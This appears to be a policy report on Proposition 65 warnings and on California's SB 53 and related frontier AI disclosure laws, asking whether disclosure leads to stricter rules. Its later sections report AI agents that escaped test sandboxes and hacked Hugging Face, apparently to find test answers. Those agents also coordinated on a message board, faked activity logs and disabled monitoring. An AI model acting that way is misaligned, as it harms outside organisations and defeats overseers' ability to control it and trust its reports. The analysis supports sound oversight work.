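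The usual wording also omits the size of the risk. About 40 per cent of Americans develop cancer at some point in their lives. Lifetime exposure at the threshold would raise the number of cases among 100,000 people from about 40,000 to 40,001. A product that exposed people to a thousand times as much could carry the same warning.

Proposition 65 warnings are much shorter than software licences and often visible before a purchase, so the studies of licences don't show that people ignore the warnings. Edward Weil, who used to enforce the law for the state, thinks people pay little attention to a general sign on an office building but a good deal to a warning that children's jewellery contains lead. Lawyers on a podcast from the law firm Bergeson & Campbell doubted that a warning at the entrance to an amusement park would make visitors turn away, though they, like Weil, were offering an informed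 opinion rather than a measurement.

Polsky and Schwarzman argue that the main purpose of the warnings was always to make companies choose safer ingredients to avoid having to print them, not to inform consumers. This is a dynamic effect in Craswell's sense. They also point out that only a small fraction of products in a typical shop carry a warning. But companies have this reason to reformulate only while they expect a warning to put customers off. If shoppers come to see warnings as meaningless, a company loses less by printing one and has less reason to change its ingredients.

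Coffee became the best-known example of over-warning. Roasting the beans produces acrylamide, a listed carcinogen, and a non-profit group sued Starbucks and other sellers. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that the companies had failed to prove that they qualified for an exemption. After widespread ridicule, the state concluded that drinking coffee posed no significant cancer risk and exempted it in 2019.

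The state has also tried to make warnings more specific. Since 2018, standard warnings have had to name at least one chemical, but companies could use a short form that mentioned only cancer or reproductive harm. New rules that took effect in January 2025 require the short form to name a chemical too, although companies may use the old version until 2028. The change will make it harder for a company that has never tested its product to add a warning just in case, though it could still name a chemical it only suspects is present.

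### From settlements to statutes

California turned the jewellery settlement into a stricter rule within months. The Lead-Containing Jewelry Law of 2006 extended the settlement's limits on lead to companies that had not signed it. A legislative committee said the bill was meant to make those standards permanent across the state. The law therefore passes the timing, citation and dependence tests unusually clearly. The death that year of a four-year-old in Minneapolis who had swallowed a lead charm may have helped the bill pass, but the lawsuit had begun two years earlier.

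When some manufacturers replaced lead with cadmium, which is also toxic, California extended the law to cover it.

The link to federal law is weaker. Recalls of Barbie and other popular toys prompted Congress to limit lead in children's products nationwide in 2008, and it would probably have acted without the California settlement.

The same federal law limited six phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, to 0.1 per cent in toys. A 2007 California law had set the same limit for the same six. Polsky and Schwarzman trace the California law to Proposition 65 because the state had already listed four of them. The bill passed narrowly, by 41 votes to 34 in the Assembly and 21 to 18 in the Senate, and Governor Schwarzenegger questioned the state's scientists about the chemicals before signing it. The listings may have helped win votes and the governor's signature, but they were probably not the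 source of the limits, which matched those the European Union had set for toys in 2005.

Another case concerned the small lead weights that mechanics attach to car wheels for balance. Some fall off, and traffic grinds them into dust that washes into rivers. In 2008 the Center for Environmental Health sent a notice to four major manufacturers under a separate part of Proposition 65 that bans discharging listed chemicals into sources of drinking water. The companies settled quickly. They already made some lead-free weights, but none had wanted to abandon lead while its competitors kept using it.

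The manufacturers then urged California to turn the settlement into law, because they feared that Chinese competitors would take over the market for lead weights. They behaved like the paint maker whose customers won't pay enough for a safer solvent. The state banned the weights in 2009, and Polsky and Schwarzman count nine other states that followed.

The list has also led to more disclosure. A 2005 law used the list to decide which cosmetic ingredients manufacturers must report to the state (Washam 2006, *California Enacts Safe Cosmetics Act*). According to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*, Proposition 65 led California to tighten its limits on emissions of ethylene oxide, hexavalent chromium and chloroform. However, the state already had an air toxics programme when voters approved Proposition 65, so it might have tightened the limits anyway.

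Polsky used to litigate Proposition 65 cases for the state, and she and Schwarzman deliberately describe the law's benefits without weighing its faults. They present their examples as illustrative rather than complete. Even so, stricter rules seem rare compared with the more than 22,000 notices that private enforcers had sent by 2017.

One reason is that the warnings contain little evidence. They don't give quantities, so legislators can't use them to set limits. In the jewellery case, the useful facts came from laboratory tests, and the settlement showed what limits companies could accept. Campaigners had a legal and financial reason to pay for such tests. SB 53, which only California's attorney general can enforce, gives people who test AI models no similar reward.

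Enforcers also don't choose cases mainly by how much harm the chemicals do. Aflatoxins, which mould produces on food, have been on the list since the 1980s, but nobody sent a notice about them until August 2025. A factory that pollutes drinking water every day for a year may face no more than $912,500 in penalties, at $2,500 a day, so such cases are less attractive than lawsuits over products that sell in large numbers. The number of notices about a chemical is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs a stricter rule.

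Settlements can weaken demand for a rule, as voluntary improvement can. A company that can comply by printing a label also has little reason to ask for a ban.

### Warnings that courts have blocked

The US First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, the government can usually require a seller to give "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its product if the requirement isn't unduly burdensome. If a warning doesn't qualify, the government needs a much stronger justification to require it.

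California listed glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as a probable carcinogen, but the EPA disagreed. In 2018 a state appeals court upheld the listing. Two years later a federal court barred California from requiring the warning, and an appeals court upheld that ruling in 2023. The state can therefore keep glyphosate on its list but can't make companies tell customers that it causes cancer.

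In 2025 a federal court reached a similar conclusion about acrylamide in food. According to National Law Review, the court found the warning controversial because scientists had not reached a consensus, and barred the attorney general and private enforcers from requiring it. The attorney general appealed that June. Part of the difficulty is that the phrase "known to the State of California to cause cancer" can describe chemicals shown to cause cancer only in animals, but many shoppers would take it to mean that the food causes cancer in people.

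In June 2026 the attorney general conceded a similar case over diethanolamine, an ingredient in some cosmetics. Private enforcers had filed more than 100 lawsuits over the chemical in 2025, and Greenberg Traurig expects the judgment to end them.

These rulings create a problem for the evidence generation argument, because supporters want disclosure most when a risk is uncertain, which is also when courts are most likely to reject a compulsory statement that the risk exists. A law requiring food companies to publish how much acrylamide their products contain would probably be easier to defend, because a company can report a measurement without endorsing a disputed conclusion. It would also give regulators more useful evidence than a warning does.

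In December 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. As in the Proposition 65 cases, it argued in part that the law unconstitutionally compels speech. The law requires facts about the data rather than a warning about risk, so the rulings on glyphosate and acrylamide don't settle whether this law does so.

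## What frontier AI disclosure laws collect and what they have produced

The frontier AI laws require developers to publish safety plans, called frameworks, and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so almost a year of results is available. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

### Four laws compared

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one template. Each defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU AI Act covers all general-purpose models and adds duties for those trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state laws' threshold. A voluntary code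 of practice explains how developers can meet those extra duties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Published | Safety framework, report on each new model | Much the same as California | Safety practices | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risk |
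| Sent only to an authority | Incident reports, summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Some incident reports | Full safety documents, incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Public summary of incidents | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 | From January 2028 | No equivalent duty |
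| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York first passed a stricter law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the original RAISE Act because it required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Before any developer had to obey that version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed it and replaced it with a disclosure law modelled on California's.

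The amended Act may still produce better evidence than SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a new office in the state's financial regulator can impose extra reporting requirements. SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, make rules only to accept federal reporting standards in place of its own. If California did that, developers might no longer have to send it incident reports. New York has a similar arrangement but would still get copies of the reports.

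Illinois developers must report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026) reports that only the attorney general can seek penalties, as in California.

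The American penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose that reporting an incident would raise the chance of a new rule by 10 percentage points, and that the rule would cost the developer $50 million. The expected cost of reporting is then $5 million, so a $1 million fine wouldn't deter concealment even if the state were certain to discover it. A European fine of 3 per cent could reach $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion, which would deter concealment if the chance of detection were above 1 in 120. A developer that hid an incident would also risk its reputation, which may matter more than the American fines.

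The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, lists the changes made to the bill to satisfy opponents, including a cut in the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the example above, a $10 million fine would have deterred concealment if the chance of detection were above one half. The final law also penalises only large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

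### What California's reporting section collects

Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. Drug makers have the same time to report serious new reactions to the FDA. Fifteen days gives an AI developer time to establish the basic facts, and it may amend its report later. But SB 53 doesn't specify when a suspicion counts as a discovery. New York's deadline is 72 hours, which can start as soon as a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

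Suppose engineers see on 1 March that a model has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, and the company finishes its investigation on 1 April. If the first logs justified a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, New York's deadline would be 4 March. In California, the company could argue that it had until 16 April. By then, officials would find it harder to check the company's account against other records, and a second developer might have had the same problem without any warning.

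If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of the Office of Emergency Services. This suits an emergency, but the first and most detailed account of the incident could end up with an agency that doesn't study AI.

The state's form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to explain which safeguard failed or how widely it was using the model. Without a measure of use, officials will have the same difficulty as NHTSA, which counts crashes without knowing how far each company's cars have driven. Ten incidents at one developer could mean that it is careless or that it runs far more AI agents than the others.

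The reports are exempt from public records requests, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them. According to the text in AGORA, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. A legislator could therefore base a bill on reports that the public can't read.

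The yearly summary, due from 1 January 2027, must be anonymised and combine the incidents. This works well for drug reactions, because the FDA receives a great many reports, but badly for an industry with a handful of large companies. If the state received three reports, it might publish only that three incidents occurred and that two involved internal use. Any detail about the model or the cause might identify the developer, but someone drafting a safety rule would need those details. New York's summary may be more useful because its office must also recommend any changes it thinks the law needs.

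Large developers must also send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. In New York, the office must approve any schedule other than quarterly. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made some of this information public. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the summaries could become a formality unless officials analyse and share them in ways that improve regulators' understanding of risk.

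### How the 2026 incidents became known

In 2026 several developers' AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, accessed outside computer systems without permission. The most serious known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that an intruder had broken into its systems and carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself.

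OpenAI said days later that its own models were responsible. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the company had been testing the models' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to the test.

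*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), a Mission Local article, summarises a later investigation by METR, a research nonprofit. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could message each other, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some had also faked parts of their activity logs.

Other incidents became public in different ways:

- OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.
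- Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts.
- Meta disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems as well.
- Reuters reported in September that OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

The public therefore learned of these events from a victim, the developers and the press, none of whom credited a report under SB 53. Hugging Face itself could have reported the breach to California, because the state accepts reports from the public. But while the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, it may choose whether to review anyone else's.

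The developers' own disclosures have limits. OpenAI detected irregular activity in May but gave outside investigators access to only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. They could explain much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents sooner. Members of Congress asked for further records with little success, and California's attorney general announced an investigation.

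### Why the state did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. The office did not explain in either statement how officials applied the law's definition to the breach.

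SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

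The first and third don't apply to the breach, because nobody reported an injury. The second probably doesn't either, since SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack by AI agents that cost 200 companies $4 million each would total $800 million, which is below that threshold.

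The fourth kind is harder to rule out. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception. The Hugging Face breach began in a test, and both KQED and Pho suggest that the exception covered it for that reason. But OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking, so if agents faked their logs to get around the company's monitoring, the exception arguably doesn't apply.

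The decision would then depend on whether the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. An official could reasonably conclude that it didn't, because the breach hurt nobody and affected only one company, but the law's description of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The attorney general or a court might eventually settle the question, but under the current interpretation developers don't have to report similar breaches.

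This gap was partly deliberate. The committee's analysis lists a late amendment that limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. Makers of medical devices, by contrast, must also report malfunctions that could cause serious harm. Under SB 53, officials will learn of most kinds of AI failure only after someone has been hurt, but they need to know about near misses to prevent the first serious injury.

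The EU code sets a separate five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, a category SB 53 lacks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the code sets deadlines by severity, while New York uses a single main deadline. New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, so New York's shorter deadline would make no difference to an event outside that definition.

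Employees could fill some of the gap, but SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and removed protection for contractors altogether. An engineer who noticed an escape while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected legal violations and so may not help if the escape broke no rule.

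### What developers publish

SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the model from theft and when it uses outside testers. The report on a new model must summarise the developer's risk assessments and their results. Developers may include this summary in a system card or model card, a longer technical document that many already publish. Much of the first year's material might therefore have been published even without the law, but a company can no longer quietly stop publishing it.

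SB 53 doesn't specify how good the safeguards or the descriptions must be. One developer might publish the test it uses and the score at which it considers a model capable of helping to make a biological weapon. Another might write that experts will review the evidence and decide. Both could satisfy the law, but only the first developer has published a figure that regulators can compare and a commitment that outsiders can check. New York asks developers to describe their practices "in detail", which may lead to more specific descriptions.

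The penalty for departing from a published framework could make this problem worse. A promise to pause development when a model reaches a stated score gives the attorney general a clear standard to enforce. Company lawyers will probably prefer a vague promise to "take appropriate measures," much as they prefer employees not to write down dangers.

AEI argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments, but SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies in its AI Safety Index, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain limits. KQED, which reported the finding in July, did not say that any of the changes broke SB 53.

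These changes are evidence of how long voluntary commitments last. They also suggest that published frameworks may not gradually become an industry standard. If four leading companies drop similar promises, an official looking for "best practice" may find fewer examples of it than a year earlier.

Outsiders can read what a developer publishes, but have more trouble checking whether it is true. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers can remove trade secrets and security details from their documents, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later see it. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that examined SB 53, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

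### Three gaps between disclosure and results

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* identifies three fallacies in laws that make AI developers disclose their training data. Daniel Ho, who re-examined the Los Angeles restaurant grades, is one of its ten authors. The paper's main American example is AB 2013, the California law that xAI has challenged, not SB 53.

Ho and his co-authors first describe a specification gap, in which a law requires information that can't achieve the law's stated purpose. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data include personal information. But a person who wants to know whether a developer used her information, or a writer checking for copied books, would need a way to search the data, and no current law requires one.

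Their second concern is weak enforcement. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and violations would probably carry penalties of up to $2,500 under a general consumer law. An honest disclosure could also help a copyright owner sue, so a developer may find it cheaper to disclose too little. Nutrition labels, the usual model for AI transparency, had similar problems. In 1994 the FDA found that the labels on 48 per cent of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, and regulators later stopped checking labels through random sampling.

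Finally, there is an impact gap if developers disclose what the law requires but don't change their practices, and the public understands no more than before. The paper cites Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who make a similar criticism.

SB 53 has a version of each gap. It is meant partly to warn the government about emerging dangers, but its definition of an incident left out the clearest warning of its first year. Its enforcement provisions are stronger than AB 2013's because it names an enforcer and sets larger penalties, though officials still have to rely heavily on companies' own accounts. The third gap is harder to assess because some companies strengthened their controls after the breaches, while several weakened their promises to pause.

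The critics' case is weaker if it assumes that the public is the main reader. Few people will read a safety framework before using a chatbot, but the Future of Life Institute compares these documents as part of its work, and journalists report its findings. Researchers also compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much developers disclose. Ten of its indicators concern training data, such as its size, sources and use of copyrighted work. Ho and his co-authors accept that an index allows comparisons between companies, but they think it is unclear what each indicator is supposed to improve.

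Their own paper includes a study of how companies have complied with AB 2013, so experts have read those disclosures closely enough to find their faults. This is good evidence against the complaint that nobody reads them, but it doesn't answer the first two criticisms, because even a diligent expert can't find information the law never required companies to disclose or check a claim without the company's records.

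### What nobody outside government knows

Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a secure portal through which developers and members of the public have been able to file reports since the start of 2026. The state has not published how many reports it has received. It is also not publicly known whether every large developer has sent its summaries of internal risk, or whether Cal OES has passed any report to the legislature.

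The first yearly summary should give some indication, but a low number would be hard to interpret. A count of zero critical safety incidents for 2026 could mean that no model caused serious harm, that developers interpreted the definition narrowly, or that one of them hid an incident. The state's current interpretation would exclude the Hugging Face breach from the total, even though it was the best-documented AI incident of the year.

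The number of incidents below the reporting threshold is even less certain. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. By September, Meta had disclosed incidents too, and reporters had found another at OpenAI. Google DeepMind and xAI may have had no incidents, or may have kept them private. Legislators can't tell from SB 53's reports whether escapes are rare accidents or a routine part of testing, because the law doesn't require developers to report most of them.

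## California's move from AI disclosure towards mandatory standards

In November 2026, two California agencies and a panel of experts recommended that the state set safety standards for AI developers and make them submit to outside testing. SB 53's disclosure requirements had been in force for less than eleven months. If the legislature adopts the recommendations, disclosure may not be the reason, because legislators had already passed a bill with some of the same requirements in 2024, before any developer had to disclose anything.

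### From a veto to a second attempt

SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans before training, put reasonable safeguards in place and be able to shut their models down. According to the California Legislature's text of the bill, developers would also have needed a yearly independent audit from January 2026, and the attorney general could have read the full results. *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Stein and Harris, 2025) adds that a company would have been liable only for mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

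Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered all large models regardless of risk (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). He also wrote that any Californian approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and proposed the expert group that produced the California Report on Frontier AI Policy. Stein and Harris compare this to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' tactic of calling for more study to delay a law. The group did recommend outside evaluation of AI models in its June 2025 report.

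SB 53 followed that September as a compromise that required transparency instead of control. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that provision to satisfy opponents, according to a California Assembly analysis. The Legislature wrote in *California SB 53* (2025) that "additional legislation may be needed" if models from smaller companies became dangerous.

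After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. Engadget calls this a reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill in 2024", but the bill before the legislature that year was SB 1047. OpenAI's August proposal was much narrower than SB 1047 and would mostly have required precautions that the company said it was already strengthening.

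In September Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). SB 813, which became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), creates a framework for independent verification organisations, outside bodies that assess AI models for safety. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Nine days after SB 813 became law, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to require outside checks, which suggests that neither law makes developers hire an auditor.

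That order, issued on 18 September, gave the agencies until 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom also asked for advice on a "kill switch" and on making companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". At a state senate hearing in October, lawmakers questioned AI executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to Leathley's *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (2026). The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it in Washington two days later.

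### What the agencies propose

Under SB 53, each large developer writes its own safety framework. The agencies want the state to set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency that would apply from training onwards. The agencies would also count more companies as large developers. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, says in the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) that a company would qualify if it spent heavily on AI research, whatever its revenue. The heavier duties could then also apply to well-funded developers with few customers.

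Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and send the state their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If a standard required that a model be unable to reach the internet during a hacking test, a verifier could try to reach it from inside the test environment and report the result to the state. Under SB 53, the state would have to rely on the developer's description of the environment.

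Verifiers have reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The agencies suggest that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers, and they want it to be able to revoke a verifier's licence. They leave it to the legislature to decide who selects and pays verifiers.

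Developers would have to report a critical safety incident within 48 hours instead of 15 days, or within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent. The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include losses of control like the Hugging Face breach. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors, whom legislators had removed from SB 53, and to former employees.

The state could order a developer to halt a model if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* says that the state would step in only if the developer could not or would not act. Independent experts would regularly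 test each developer's shutdown procedure, partly to check that the model could not resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The agencies accept that it is hard to stop a model that already runs on servers outside its developer's control.

The power to order a shutdown would depend on good reporting. The July attack lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause only after Hugging Face had stopped them, so an official with this power would not have known which company to order to act during the attack.

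The last proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research, and the state could cap the practice. The package adds several new disclosure duties alongside the substantive rules.

The proposed standards are not yet binding. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that on 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators could not introduce it until they returned on 7 December, so it was still a draft at the start of December. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom was by then planning an order that would let agencies prepare to carry out the new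 laws before they passed.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature from January on standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown powers. His statement did not mention a cap on self-improvement, though he said he would go further "where the evidence says we need to". Wiener, who has won a seat in Congress, plans to introduce a federal bill.

### Applying the four tests

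Much of the package is older than SB 53, which makes the timing test hard to pass.

| Proposal in November 2026 | Earlier version |
|---|---|
| Independent testing or audits | SB 1047 in 2024, and an early version of SB 53 |
| Ability to shut a model down | SB 1047 |
| Faster and wider incident reports | SB 53, with a 15-day deadline and a narrower definition |
| Limits on AI that designs its successor | No equivalent in SB 1047 or SB 53 |

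SB 53's reports could not have prompted the first two ideas. Campaigners were also seeking stronger oversight before developers had filed much. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), which reviews a proposed ballot initiative on oversight of certain frontier AI companies, is dated 20 January, less than three weeks after SB 53 took effect. SB 53's reports came early enough to have prompted the wider incident reports and the limits on self-improvement, but only through confidential filings, because the first public summary is not due until January.

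The evidence cited for California's proposals appears to come from sources other than its disclosure law. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California justifies the proposals by citing dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The announcement mentions no filing under SB 53, and the known incidents came to light in other ways.

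The filings could still have influenced the report privately. The Office of Emergency Services advised on the report, and secrecy rules would explain why nobody quoted the filings. Developers' summaries of risk from internal use would have been most useful for the section on self-improvement. If the agencies relied on those summaries there, SB 53 contributed more than the announcement suggests.

Even an open citation would be only modest evidence that the cited material shaped a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, a study of comments on federal AI policy, cites earlier work on 854 federal rules. In that work, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may cite a comment to show a court that they considered it.

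The study examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals. Businesses introduced less evidence than other commenters in comments of equal length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Only about half of the cited research had been peer reviewed. The organisations that know most about AI models therefore did not document the most in their comments, which supports the argument for requiring them to report. However, the researchers counted references to sources, which could miss unpublished tests that a company described without citing anything. The findings also may not apply to California, because the comments were federal and California's agencies worked with a small panel of experts.

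The audits and shutdown capability would probably look much the same without SB 53, since SB 1047 provided a model for both. The 48-hour deadline and wider definition of an incident depend on SB 53 because they amend it. To propose them, officials needed a well-documented event that the law didn't cover, and they got that from outside the reporting system.

Two states have adopted audit requirements without first collecting disclosures on the same subject. Illinois will require independent audits of frontier developers from 2028, a decision its legislature made before the state's own reporting duties had begun. California now requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, an area where SB 53 collects no information, under SB 1119, which was signed in September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. New York moved in the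 opposite direction when it replaced the original RAISE Act with a disclosure law. But these states watch one another, so Illinois may have drawn on California's experience.

### What SB 53 contributed without its data

Because of SB 53, legislators can lower a threshold or shorten a deadline in an existing law instead of defining a frontier developer from scratch. SB 53 also gave the Office of Emergency Services a role, which the new proposals would expand by having the office investigate after every shutdown order. The law's definitions may have narrowed the debate. CalMatters notes that the agencies considered only catastrophic risk, leaving out harms such as discrimination and job losses.

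California's disclosure law may have helped most by failing visibly. After the state said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the reporting threshold, critics could point to the exact provision that needed changing. Weak reporting on medical devices had similarly helped to produce a stronger law in 1990.

Pho reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. The first audits under that bill would have been due in 2026, and an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI's test environment was not secure, though nobody can know. It is harder to blame SB 53 for crowding out those audits, because Newsom had vetoed them a year before he signed SB 53, and the weaker version that legislators dropped in 2025 would not have started until 2030.

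Newsom had asked for empirical evidence in 2024, and by September 2026 he had enough to change his mind. Most of the publicly known evidence came from accidents. Politics probably mattered too. He is a likely presidential candidate, and *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan, as Trump aides struggle* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes him presenting the report at a time when a series of technology outages had alarmed the public.

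### The attorney general's suit

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company kept testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which long predate SB 53. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and other accounts do not mention a claim under SB 53 either.

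It would have been awkward for Bonta to claim that OpenAI failed to report the breach, since another state office had already said no report was due. His allegation that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety resembles SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 allows only modest fines, whereas he wants a court to change how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the practices he challenges.

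Some of Bonta's evidence came from OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* adds that he alleges more than 80 losses of control and that the suit followed a state investigation. As with investment trusts in the 1930s, an investigation seems to have been more useful to officials than routine filings.

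OpenAI complains that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found. It has some reason to feel penalized for its openness, because it published detailed accounts of its failures and the state used them against it. Other developers may decide to publish less, which makes a legal duty to report more important. But the risk that the state will use their reports against them also gives developers more reason to interpret that duty narrowly. Bonta, however, says that OpenAI's lack of transparency has hidden the full extent of its violations.

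If he wins, a judge could impose conduct rules on one company before the legislature has passed any for the industry.

### The case against moving now

President Trump's administration opposes mandatory rules. At the end of September, leading AI executives met him in Washington and endorsed self-regulation. The resulting White House accord is voluntary. If companies follow it, it might achieve some of what a law would, and sooner. However, the public has to rely on the companies' promises, and leading developers had already backed away from their promises to pause.

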